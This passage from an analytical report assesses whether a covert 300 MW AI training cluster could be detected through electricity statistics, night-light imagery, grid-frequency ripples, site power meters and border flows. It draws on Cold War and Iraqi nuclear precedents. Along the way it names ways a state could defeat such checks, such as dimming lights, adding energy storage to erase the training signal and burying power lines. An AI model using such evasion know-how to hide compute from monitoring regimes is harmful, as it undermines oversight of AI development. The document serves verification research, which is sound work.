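*Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022), a review, found that night light was the most common satellite input for estimates of energy use, and that most studies used some form of regression. If analysts fitted such a regression to the host state's own consumption figures, any false entries would bias the estimates, as they would in the power-plant models that use national averages. Analysts therefore have to fit it to countries with trustworthy statistics and assume that the same relationship holds in the host state.

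*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that assumption. It compared Black Marble light with local output or income in Brazil, Italy, the United States, Indonesia and Kenya from 2012 to 2019. In Italy and the United States, and roughly in Brazil, a 1 per cent difference in light went with a difference of about 1 per cent in output or income, even for the smallest areas. In Indonesia the elasticity was below one for districts and rose towards one for whole provinces. Predicting the level of activity from light also required a local figure to set the conversion rate. For electricity in a secretive state, that figure would come from the government suspected of hiding the cluster.

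### Why light and electricity drift apart

Satellites detect light from street lamps and other outdoor lights, which use perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a country's electricity, and light that escapes through windows. Estimates of the remaining electricity use assume that brighter places also use more power for everything else, but several things can change that relationship.

Replacing street lamps can change the light a satellite records much more than it changes electricity use. Cities have been replacing orange sodium lamps with white LEDs, which need about half the power to light the same street. LEDs also emit part of their light as blue, below the shortest wavelength that the VIIRS satellite sensor detects, so a city can look dimmer from space when its streets are as bright as before. If street lighting uses 1 per cent of a city's electricity and the new lamps halve that, total consumption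 falls by 0.5 per cent. The recorded light might fall by a third, and an analyst using a regression to estimate consumption from it would infer a much larger drop.

Night lights can miss large industrial uses of electricity. Henderson and colleagues remark that a rise in steel output adds more visible light than an equal rise in software output. An aluminium smelter uses terawatt-hours of electricity a year indoors, so opening one greatly increases a country's electricity use but hardly makes it brighter. *Place-Based Policy from Space* reports Swedish evidence that light closely follows population density and the number of workplaces, but only weakly follows wages and income.

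According to *Place-Based Policy from Space* (2026), elasticities differ between DMSP and VIIRS data and between urban and rural areas, so a study's conclusion can also depend on which satellite data it uses.

Kyrgyzstan's ban on evening outdoor lighting at government buildings made some places darker while saving little electricity. A town that switches off its street lamps at midnight appears bright in a DMSP image and dark in a VIIRS one. In oil-producing countries, flares of waste gas give off light without using any electricity. Henderson and colleagues left Equatorial Guinea out of their study because nearly all its light came from flares.

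### Checking official growth figures

Economists have used light mainly to check gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Henderson and colleagues compared light with official GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that 1 per cent more light went with about 0.3 per cent more GDP. For 30 countries with very poor statistics, they then averaged the official growth rate with the rate predicted from light, weighting them about equally. Myanmar, for example, had reported growth of 10 per cent a year. The rate predicted from light was 3.3 per cent, and the combined estimate was 6.5 per cent.

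The weights depend on how accurate GDP figures are assumed to be in countries with good statistics. Under the other assumptions Henderson and colleagues tried, Myanmar's combined figure would range from about 5 to 7 per cent. Berliant and Weiss (2013), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a comment on the paper, object to the model itself and outline an alternative that can include prices. Prices matter because people use more light when electricity gets cheaper, even if they are no richer.

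Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, used the method to test whether governments exaggerate GDP growth. He used DMSP light data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. The same growth in light went with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. He concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's publication of the same title, true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent.

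The weak point is the assumption that nothing else makes autocracies produce more GDP per unit of light. If their growth came more from windowless factories, accurate figures would look inflated. In an April 2018 draft of the paper, Martinez argues that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity can't explain the result. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections, which is hard to explain by factories. But the 35 per cent is an average over many countries, so it doesn't show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

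Only part of this carries over to electricity. Overstating growth by 0.7 points a year makes GDP 15 per cent too high after twenty years, whereas the reference cluster adds 2.6 per cent once to the consumption of a country that otherwise uses 100 TWh. Martinez's test also looks for reported activity that the light doesn't support, while a state with a covert cluster has activity that it doesn't report. If the state leaves the cluster's 2.6 TWh out of both generation and consumption, it publishes a total of 100 TWh, and the light would be consistent with that false total.

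Comparing light with the true total of electricity use wouldn't help much either. With an elasticity of 0.49, an ordinary 2.6 per cent rise in electricity use would make the country 1.3 per cent brighter, but the same rise from the cluster would not. Henderson and colleagues' estimates imply that the difference between actual growth in light over thirteen years and the growth predicted from income had a standard deviation of about 36 per cent. Light may track electricity use more closely than income, but the error would have to be as low as about 0.4 per cent for a gap of 1.3 per cent to reach a detection ratio of 3.

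Night lights are a better check if the state hides the 2.6 TWh by adding it to household consumption in one small region. If homes there used 5 TWh, the published figure would rise by about half. A real increase of that size should make the region about 20 per cent brighter, provided its homes follow the national pattern. If the region didn't brighten that much, analysts would have a reason to ask for the billing records.

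### The cluster at night

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, inside a building that usually has few windows. Its outdoor lights are for guards, car parks and loading bays, and they don't get brighter when the chips use more power.

If the reference cluster uses 0.01 per cent of its power for outdoor lighting, that is 30 kilowatts, enough for 300 lamps of 100 watts each. If the lamps turn 40 per cent of their power into light that VIIRS can detect, and the ground reflects a tenth of that, about 1,200 watts of light go upwards. The reflector in Puerto Rico sent up about 13 watts and raised the reading by 0.43 units, so the cluster would add about 40 units if all its light fell within one pixel. That increase would be obvious on dark farmland but easy to overlook in a bright industrial suburb.

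Going from the 40 units back to the cluster's megawatts doesn't work, because all these sites would have the same brightness:

| Site with 30 kW of outdoor lighting | Total power (MW) | Share used for outdoor lighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference cluster | 300 | 0.01% |
| Smaller data centre | 30 | 0.1% |
| Warehouse | 1 | 3% |
| Lorry park | 0.03 | 100% |

The state could also switch off nearly all the lights. A site in a dark rural area could keep about 370 watts of outdoor lamps on, or three or four of the 300, and stay under 0.5 units, the detection limit NASA sets for Black Marble's daily maps. Guards could use infrared cameras, but only with a few infrared lamps, because VIIRS detects the shorter infrared wavelengths.

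### What light can still add

The most general use of night-light images is to improve estimates of household and commercial demand. In the independent estimate for the country using 100 TWh, the error was 2.0 TWh for homes and 2.2 TWh for services. Assuming that the images would halve both errors is generous, because light follows electricity use only loosely. Under that assumption, and using the fuel count for coal plants, the error of the residual would fall from 5.2 to 4.5 TWh and the cluster's detection ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.58. With perfect generation figures, the ratio would rise from 0.7 to about 1.0. The images probably help more with changes than with levels. For example, they can confirm that a city's new suburbs exist when a government attributes a jump in demand to them.

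A country short of electricity might have to take the cluster's 300 MW from other customers. In Kyrgyzstan, 300 MW is a sixth of average output, and the state might cut off whole districts to supply the cluster. Black Marble's daily images are well suited to detecting such cuts. Studies listed by Wang and colleagues used VIIRS to track the return of power to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria and to measure the reliability of supply in the Indian state of Maharashtra.

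Night-light images would show only power cuts that last late into the night. Grids are usually shortest of power in the early evening, but the VIIRS sensor passes at 1:30 a.m., when demand is low and the operator may be able to supply both the cluster and everybody else. Drought, fuel shortages and broken lines also cause blackouts, so analysts would need to find districts that went dark while reservoirs were full and power stations were running.

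Night lights can also help analysts choose where to look. A site where hundreds of builders work for a year or more will often have floodlights, so a new bright pixel beside a high-voltage line in empty country is worth checking with a sharper daytime image. Mines, roads and housing create a great many such pixels in a large country every year, so a list of them would be useful only alongside other signs, such as a new substation or cooling plant.

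Night-light records could also reveal a factory that has gone dark while its owner still reports full production. The owner could cheaply hide the closure by leaving the lights on. Keeping 200 kilowatts of lamps burning for 12 hours every night at an idle smelter would use about 0.9 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost $44,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour. Heat from the potrooms would be a much better guide to whether the smelter was making metal. But night lights could still expose a false report if the people who close the plant are not the people who file its returns, and nobody arranges to keep the lights on.

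## Would the load show up in the grid's own behaviour?

A large load affects the whole network as well as its own meter, because generators slow when demand rises. This lowers the frequency of the electricity, which anyone can measure with a small sensor plugged into a wall socket. The host state can't edit those measurements, just as it can't edit what a night-light satellite records.

### One frequency across many countries

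On a synchronous grid all the large generators turn in step, and the frequency is nearly the same everywhere. Continental Europe's grid runs from Portugal to Turkey, so a sensor in Lisbon responds when a big Turkish power station fails. A grid that connects to its neighbours only through direct-current lines, as Great Britain's does, has a frequency of its own. To measure it, analysts would need a sensor inside the country, which could be in an embassy.

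Two accidents in the United States show how much the grid's frequency can change when a large load suddenly disconnects. Both happened on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains and normally runs at 60 hertz (Hz, cycles a second). *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fault in July 2024 caused about 1,500 MW of load, much of it data centres, to drop off at once, and the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW in Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on one line, and the frequency reached 60.092 Hz, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a report for the regional grid operator PJM. Ting Labs says that some of its 1.4 million sensors on the network recorded the change from thousands of miles away.

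If the frequency was close to 60 Hz before each accident, every 1,000 MW moved it by 24 to 31 millihertz (mHz, thousandths of a hertz). The reference cluster would then move it by 7 to 9 mHz if it switched off all at once. The frequency of a large grid typically varies by 10 to 50 mHz, and power stations and factories cause steps of similar size. A new cluster also tends to start up in stages over weeks, so there may be no single step to find.

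### The ripple from training

Analysts can also look for the power swings that training causes. Thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and they repeat this about once a second. Chatterjee (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, puts the resulting slow oscillations at 0.1 to 1 Hz.

Spinning generators resist changes in speed because they store kinetic energy. The frequency changes at a rate of f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E), where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the imbalance between supply and demand, and E is the stored energy. If demand rises and falls smoothly fₘ times a second, by ΔP either side of its average, the size of the ripple in the frequency is

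frequency change = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E × 2π × fₘ)

Faster swings have less effect because the generators have less time to speed up or slow down.

If a cluster's load swings by 100 MW once a second on a 50 Hz grid that stores 5,000 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, the grid's frequency ripples by 50 × 100 / (2 × 5,000,000 × 6.28), or about 0.00008 Hz (0.08 mHz). A running power station stores perhaps four or five seconds of its full output, so this grid would have more than 1,000 GW of generators running. An island grid with about 10 GW running would store 50 gigawatt-seconds, and the same swing would cause a ripple of 8 mHz.

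A swing of 100 MW either side of the average would be extreme for the reference cluster. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that large clusters can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, but some of those clusters are far bigger. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) reports measured swings of 10 to 15 MW from a data centre rated at 100 MW on the network of the American utility Dominion Energy. In the same proportion, the reference cluster would swing by 30 to 45 MW from top to bottom, or roughly 20 MW either side of its average.

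| Stored energy (gigawatt-seconds) | Ripple from ±100 MW (mHz) | Ripple from ±20 MW (mHz) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 8 | 1.6 |

The grid's frequency normally drifts over minutes, so analysts can filter the drift out. Noise at around one cycle a second is harder to remove. If a good sensor's readings scatter by 0.5 mHz, which is a guess, the 0.08 mHz ripple is about a sixth of the scatter. Averaging five minutes of data at ten readings a second would cut the error to about 0.013 mHz, or about a sixth of the ripple. The 0.016 mHz ripple would need about an hour and a half of data to reach five times the error.

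That calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the training keeps perfect time. Slow chips, heat and network congestion change the length of each cycle, which spreads the ripple over a range of frequencies. The formula also treats the grid as one rigid mass. At one swing a second, generators near the cluster absorb much of the change before distant ones can respond. (The opposite can happen if the swing matches one of the grid's natural rhythms, in which case a small load might cause a large oscillation far away.)

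Energy storage or other smoothing equipment on the site would reduce the signal. Installing it wouldn't be suspicious, since grid operators want such loads to be steadier. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has considered requiring such equipment.

On a large grid, even a clear ripple would be weak evidence of a covert cluster, because declared AI data centres cause the same ripple. The method works best on a small grid with no declared clusters. Consumption of 2.6 TWh would probably show up in such a grid's electricity balance anyway, but the sensor is still useful because its readings don't depend on the state's accounts.

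### What grid operators have recorded

Most of the evidence about oscillations comes from utilities' own instruments. Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, reports that ERCOT saw swings of about 40 MW at a large load in July 2024. That October it saw swings of about 50 MW peak to peak at 23 Hz, much faster than the usual training cycle. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, list two more cases at Dominion, one at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz and the other at 1 to 11 Hz.

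Power station owners have their own reason to investigate fast oscillations, which can twist a generator's shaft back and forth until the metal wears out. In one of Zhang and Rose's examples, the oscillation matches the shaft's natural frequency, which makes the twisting ten times stronger. A 100 MW generator could then safely tolerate a continuous swing of only 1 MW. A covert cluster that caused this would draw the attention of engineers at nearby power stations, although they might work for the government hiding it.

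Mishra and colleagues show how well a utility can locate an oscillating load. In July 2025, a line outage in a part of Virginia full of data centres left another line close to its limit, with its power swinging by 10 to 15 MW. The operators suspected that the grid had become unstable. Analysts found a 0.4 Hz oscillation in data from time-synchronised sensors at four substations. By comparing the swings on each line, they traced it to one of two supply connections at a single data centre. The oscillation had begun before the outage, which only shifted more of it onto one line.

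The nearest power station on that network, a 700 MW plant, showed no relevant response. The swing had split among several lines and transformers on the way. If a nearby power station doesn't respond to a swing of 10 or 15 MW, a sensor two countries away is unlikely to detect a similar load.

The frequency of the data centre's cycling also changed over the year. It was about 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, but the most common frequency over the whole period was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared nearly a year after the site opened. Mishra and colleagues don't establish that the data centre was training AI, so this is evidence about one large computing load, not a pattern that analysts could look for elsewhere.

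In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, issued an alert on computing loads. It did so after seeing sudden cuts in demand by large customers and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies. One is to install fault recorders, which take detailed readings during disturbances, for computing loads. Another includes asking each site whether it will train AI, run finished models or mine cryptocurrency.

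Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report back by August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the seven actions. So even in North America, many sites may lack the instruments analysts would want.

### Finding the place

Locating a load from outside is much harder than tracing it through a utility's own substations. For a sudden event, analysts can compare when the frequency change reaches different sensors. If the change travels at 500 km a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second misplaces the source by about 50 km. A steady ripple has no start to time, so analysts would have to compare its strength and phase at many places.

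Voltage gives a better clue to location because it depends more on nearby conditions. In the July 2026 event, Ting Labs recorded the large rises and dips mainly in northern Virginia and neighbouring Maryland, while small rises reached the far west of the Eastern Interconnection. Ting Labs does not say how precisely its network could have located the data centres without the news reports. A foreign government is unlikely to have a million sensors in the host state's homes.

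Data centres can also distort the voltage. Their power electronics may draw current unevenly, which adds higher frequencies, called harmonics, to the supply. Sensors in nearby buildings might detect the distortion, but factory motor drives and solar inverters cause it too, and filters reduce it. Strong distortion would be a reason to look for a large electronic load in the area, but identifying that load as an AI cluster would require other evidence.

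### A meter at a known site

The ripple is much easier to detect on the cable that supplies the site, where the rest of the grid doesn't dilute it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an outside inspector could use a meter on that cable to tell training from inference (running finished models).

The simulated data centre ran one dominant job, with eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. In half of the simulations the dominant job was training, and in the other half it was inference, which fluctuates without a regular rhythm. The method splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each rhythm in each piece. It then searches for a strong rhythm that persists from piece to piece, even if it gradually speeds up or slows down. Sonar operators and astronomers use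 the same technique to follow faint signals.

The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of inference cases. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. The strongest attempt to disguise training still failed over a full day in at least 87 per cent of runs, and in small-scale tests it needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the same result.

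The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter is far too slow, and so are control-room instruments that report every few seconds. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day unless inspectors combined the results.

All these results come from simulated data. In the simulation, the chips' power falls by about 30 per cent of its peak when they switch from calculating to exchanging results, a bigger swing than Mishra and colleagues measured at their site. The search also covers only 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, and the most common rhythm at that site was slower. Inspectors could search lower frequencies, but they would have to analyse longer stretches of data. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other loads with a similar cycle would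 set off the alarm, and that enough energy storage could erase the signal completely.

The larger limit for finding a covert cluster is that someone has to install the meter. Inspectors can do that only at sites they know about, and only if the agreement lets them enter and install one. The method can therefore check an owner's claims about a declared data centre, but it can't search a country for an undeclared one.

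### What neighbouring countries can learn

A neighbour's border meters can show a large load switching on, as well as yearly trade totals. Suppose the host state has a tenth of the spinning generators on a shared grid. When 300 MW of load switches on, every generator on the grid slows slightly and gives up some stored energy, so for the first few seconds about 270 MW of the cluster's power comes from abroad. The host state's controls then raise the output of its own power stations, and the flows across the border return to the agreed schedule.

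The July 2026 accident shows this in reverse, with load lost instead of added. PJM tracks its "area control error", which compares the power crossing its borders with the schedule and corrects for frequency. The error went from −246 to +3,928 MW, a change close to the size of the lost load, and returned to its permitted range in about nine minutes. PJM's neighbours could have detected such a large surplus. They would have much more trouble detecting 300 MW of load added in stages, because ordinary changes in demand also push the flows away from the schedule.

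Once the border flows have settled, they show only how much the host state imports or exports. If its own power stations supply the cluster, these flows look the same as before. Neighbours also have to pool their readings, because power can enter over one border and leave over another.

Fast sensors on the border lines might help if the cluster is close by. Mishra and colleagues compared changes in power with changes in voltage to work out which end of a line an oscillation came from. A neighbour could try the same calculation, which would at least show whether the oscillating load was on its own side of the border. Direct-current links reveal much less, because operators set how much power flows through them, and that flow need not change when a load switches on across the border.

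## Did Cold War analysts find hidden nuclear plants through their electricity?

In the 1950s, American analysts tried to work out how much electricity the Soviet Union's secret nuclear sites used, so they could estimate how much bomb material the sites could make. They had no meters or sensors inside the country.

### Why enrichment resembles AI computing

The largest of these loads came from uranium enrichment. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, but bomb makers usually want uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. In gaseous diffusion, the main enrichment method at the time, pumps pushed a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in turn, and the lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, got through slightly more often.

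The pumps run day and night, so a diffusion plant's load is large and flat, like an AI cluster's. According to Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, a CIA nuclear analyst's account that the agency released in 1994, a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it uses. Likewise, twice as many megawatts will run twice as many chips of a given type. The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew about 2,000 MW, according to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*. That is nearly seven times as much as the reference cluster draws.

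### A photograph of a control room

Three sites in the Urals interested the CIA most. Verkh-Neyvinsk, north of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), had a diffusion plant. Kyshtym, to the south, made plutonium. Nizhnyaya Tura, further north, was a closed complex whose purpose nobody in Washington knew. The Soviet government classified the region's power system, and its censors checked every published article.

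The CIA's economists used the residual method. They estimated how many kilowatt-hours the region generated, subtracted ordinary consumption and attributed the rest to the nuclear sites. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled Boston's power supply before joining the agency, tried to trace the transmission lines into each site and calculate how many megawatts they delivered. Lowenhaupt recalls that managers doubted whether either method, or both together, would ever produce a reliable figure.

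In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the Sverdlovsk control room that ran the Urals grid. A large diagram on the wall had a panel for each power station and main substation, with lines connecting them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and somebody had cropped the picture. Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant or which way was north.

He recognised one long panel because its line connections matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation that served Sverdlovsk, and that another line arrived there from the South Urals power station. This let him identify several more panels. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators. The South Urals panel had eight such dots and the Mid-Urals panel had five, matching the generator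 counts a British delegation had reported after visiting both stations in 1957.

The cropping had removed the lines that mattered most for Verkh-Neyvinsk, those from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station. A Soviet book gave the length of the first line from the station "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway on a map and arrived at Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. The US Air Force had also floated camera balloons across the Soviet Union, and one found in the water off Iceland had photographed the line's route. The line passed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil without connecting to it, so Reeves concluded that the power station existed to supply the two nuclear sites.

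He decided that ten lines fed the Verkh-Neyvinsk complex, and he used the output of the surrounding power stations to calculate how much power the lines carried. In April 1959 he gave these estimates:

| Site | Estimated power (MW) | Margin | Range (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, uranium enrichment | 1,000 | ±15% | 850–1,150 |
| Kyshtym, plutonium reactor | 150 | ±30% | 105–195 |
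| Nizhnyaya Tura, purpose unknown | Up to 100 | Not given | 0–100 |

Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura (clouds covered Kyshtym). Analysts who studied the substations in the pictures judged Reeves's figure for the enrichment plant to be about 10 per cent too high, which puts the load near 900 MW. They were also estimating, because nobody had the Soviet meter readings, and Lowenhaupt was an admiring colleague of Reeves. Even so, 10 per cent is much smaller than the 27 to 30 per cent error in current satellite measurements of a power station's carbon dioxide.

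The reference cluster would fall between Verkh-Neyvinsk and Kyshtym in size. With error margins like Reeves's, an analyst could have estimated its load to within 45 to 90 MW, closely enough to distinguish it from most factories.

### What Reeves had to start with

Reeves measured plants that the CIA already knew about or suspected. His job was to collect data on power stations and lines near those sites, so he knew which panels on the wall mattered.

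He took three months to understand the photograph and two more to work out its implications. He drew on 103 Soviet newspaper and journal references, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Many of the prisoners' reports came from requests he had sent out two years earlier.

He was also lucky. He found a 1948 report of a Moscow conference that set out the plan for expanding the Urals grid. The book that gave the length of the line came out just when he needed it, in late 1958, to mark forty years of electric power in the region. He then found a second copy of the *Ogonyok* picture, cropped slightly higher, which showed a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk that was missing from the first copy.

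The CIA located other sites mostly through people. It chose its target at Tomsk, in Siberia, without using evidence about electricity. A German prisoner who had worked there as a tailor reported that 12,000 convicts had gone to work in a fenced area near his shop, and that his supervisor had said it would be an atomic plant. The CIA also obtained a fur hat with traces of slightly enriched uranium from a man who had recently lived in Tomsk. In August 1957, a U-2 flew over the spot the tailor had described and photographed a reactor area, diffusion buildings and a 400 MW power station.

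Missing data supported analysts' existing suspicions about Krasnoyarsk, further east. A defector had already told the CIA about trainloads of mining equipment going there. By 1952 every administrative centre around the suspected site had disappeared from a list that the Soviet government published each year.

In *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Bukharin finds that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that made bomb material. He credits overhead photography above all. American analysts seem to have studied the grid mainly to work out how much power a site drew once they had found it.

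### The search for unexplained demand in 1961

Analysts once started with the electricity and looked for the user. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) estimated that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity, not counting power sent over a long line from the Volga. Another 3,500 to 4,000 MW was planned or under construction. The centre had been asked to search the area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might account for so much power.

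The search "proved fruitless". The analysts had early satellite images as well as U-2 photographs, but cloud, haze and drifting snow covered much of the region. Between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk, the next big city to the south, they could see the ground through only a few gaps, so they could not tell whether the missing industry was under the clouds or did not exist.

Capacity is a poor basis for such a search, because every grid needs spare units for winter peaks and breakdowns. If the stations ran at 60 per cent of capacity on average, the region used about 3,900 MW. If that 60 per cent were wrong by five percentage points, the estimate would be wrong by 325 MW, which is more than the reference cluster draws.

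The photographs produced one lead, two probable 110-kilovolt lines that ran into a cloud-covered area near the small town of Arti, where maps showed no industry that needed them. The analysts had a few reports of a chemical plant there but suspected that the power might serve some purpose they didn't know about. None of the ten closed nuclear cities that Bukharin lists is near Arti, so the lines probably didn't supply a nuclear plant.

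### From megawatts to bomb material

Bukharin reports that in 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants but was very uncertain about their efficiency, and so about how much uranium they enriched.

The possible error was large. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and American diffusion plants of the period used very roughly 3,000 kilowatt-hours for each. At that rate, a plant drawing 900 MW all year would produce

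900,000 kW × 8,760 hours / 3,000 ≈ 2.6 million SWU

Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, puts the capacity at Verkh-Neyvinsk at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962. An analyst in 1959 who assumed American efficiency would therefore have overestimated the output by a factor of 1.5 to 3, even though the power figure was nearly right.

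The Soviet Union then changed to gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that the earlier method used. Podvig reports that a centrifuge plant built at the same site between 1964 and 1966 added about 0.72 million SWU a year, or 40 per cent of the site's earlier capacity. Even at 200 kilowatt-hours per SWU, several times what modern centrifuges need, the new plant would have drawn only 16 MW. That is less than 2 per cent of the load Reeves had measured, and well within his margin of error.

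American intelligence missed the Soviet switch from diffusion to centrifuges. In July 1964 it judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, based on the size of the Soviet diffusion plants. By 1971, according to Podvig's figures, centrifuges provided nearly four-fifths of the site's capacity.

An analyst who finds a 300 MW AI cluster would have the same difficulty, since that much power could run anywhere from about 100,000 H100-equivalents on Huawei's chips to 300,000 on NVIDIA's newer ones. AI chips have improved steadily, without a jump like the one from diffusion to centrifuges. But at the present pace, computing per watt would rise sixtyfold, roughly the advantage of a modern centrifuge over diffusion, in nine to twelve years. A limit on computing that inspectors checked only by measuring power use would be out of date long before then.

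### Tarmiya

Iraq hid an enrichment plant from analysts who were looking for power lines. The plant used electromagnetic separation, in which strong magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ones curve more tightly. The United States had used the method for its first bombs and then abandoned it as slow and wasteful. Davis and Kay, who went to Iraq as inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the method suited Iraq because electricity there was cheap and its large hydroelectric capacity stood idle much of the time.

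The main plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 km north of Baghdad. It had its own 175 MW substation, and about 130 transformers of 1 MW each stood in two buildings beside the main hall. An underground 30-kilovolt line supplied the site from a larger substation several kilometres away. In a 1993 talk, *Iraqi Inspections*, Kay instead said that the Iraqis had run 150 MW underground for 25 km. The shorter distance is easier to believe, because 150 MW at 30 kilovolts requires nearly 2,900 amperes per phase, and engineers would normally use a higher voltage to send that much power 25 km.

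According to Kay, American intelligence had a weak report from a human source that Tarmiya might be a nuclear site. Photo interpreters disagreed because they saw no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power supply. The site looked like many other industrial complexes around Baghdad. It needed no fence of its own because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Kay says the Iraqis buried the power line because somebody had told them photo interpreters look for power. They had also seen American satellite intelligence during their war with Iran, and had learned from it what the satellites could detect.

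The interpreters' rule was sensible because a plant of this kind needs a great deal of electricity. They went wrong by treating the lack of a visible power line as evidence that the site had no power, even though the country they were watching knew the rule.

American analysts were also looking for a different kind of plant. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that they had discounted electromagnetic separation as inefficient, and that most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. During the war, analysts guessed that Tarmiya was a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A pilot diverted from another mission then hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance photographs showed cranes and crowds of workers pulling out objects that Kay compares to giant frisbees, and American bombers returned to destroy the site.

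The first UN inspection team, in May 1991, used Tarmiya's power supply as evidence. The size of the substation and the layout of the hall suggested electromagnetic separation. But the inspectors also had help from a defector who said he had been an electrical engineer on the project, and they later photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying equipment away. Iraq had told them that Tarmiya was a transformer factory, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

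Electricity statistics would not have exposed Tarmiya before the war. The main hall had room for 70 separators, but only 8 were running when the bombing began. If the load rose in proportion to the number running, the site was drawing about 20 MW, or less than 0.2 TWh a year. The supply line and substation were in place long before the demand arose, so analysts had a better chance of finding unexplained equipment than unexplained consumption.

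### What has changed since

Better imagery has helped the searcher most. Analysts in 1961 had images from only a few passes, partly obscured by cloud. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every few days, and radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and in the dark. Analysts can also go back through old images. Once the grass has grown back, a buried cable can't be seen, but archived images would show the several kilometres of open trench leading to a new building.

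Waste heat can also reveal a hidden plant. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, asked for the first plutonium plant to be moved beside a lake, because steam from cooling towers would give it away. A lake would hide a plant less well today, because thermal sensors on satellites can detect warm water. Analysts also used heat to check Soviet claims. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt describes counting the cooling towers in a Soviet film about a new reactor in 1958. The Soviet delegation claimed that the reactor turned 22 per cent of its heat into electricity, but the three working towers, each able to remove at least 200 MW of heat, implied about 15 per cent.

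Public data helps both analysts and states trying to hide AI data centres. Reeves needed months to draw a map of power stations and lines that an analyst today can often download. But a state can also read published lists of the features that reveal an AI data centre, such as a large substation and rows of cooling equipment, so it no longer needs leaked intelligence to learn what to bury or disguise.

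A cluster is easier to hide in a larger grid. The reference cluster's demand would have equalled nearly 5 per cent of the Urals grid's capacity in 1961, but the 2.6 TWh it uses a year is only about 0.2 per cent of Russia's consumption today. Reeves could work out the supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk partly because one power station existed mainly to feed two secret sites. Modern networks have more lines and loops. In a dense network, power reaches a substation by many routes at once, and an outsider with a map of the lines can't tell how much each one carries.

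A state hiding an AI cluster also has more similar sites to hide it among. In 1959 very few customers anywhere drew hundreds of megawatts day and night, and most of those were smelters, which were easy to recognise. Companies now openly build AI data centres of that size, with the same buildings, cooling and substations that a covert cluster would need. If a state declared a 300 MW site as an ordinary commercial data centre, an analyst using Reeves's methods could trace every power line into it and calculate its power use exactly without learning what the chips were doing.

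## What does illegal cryptocurrency mining show about hidden load?

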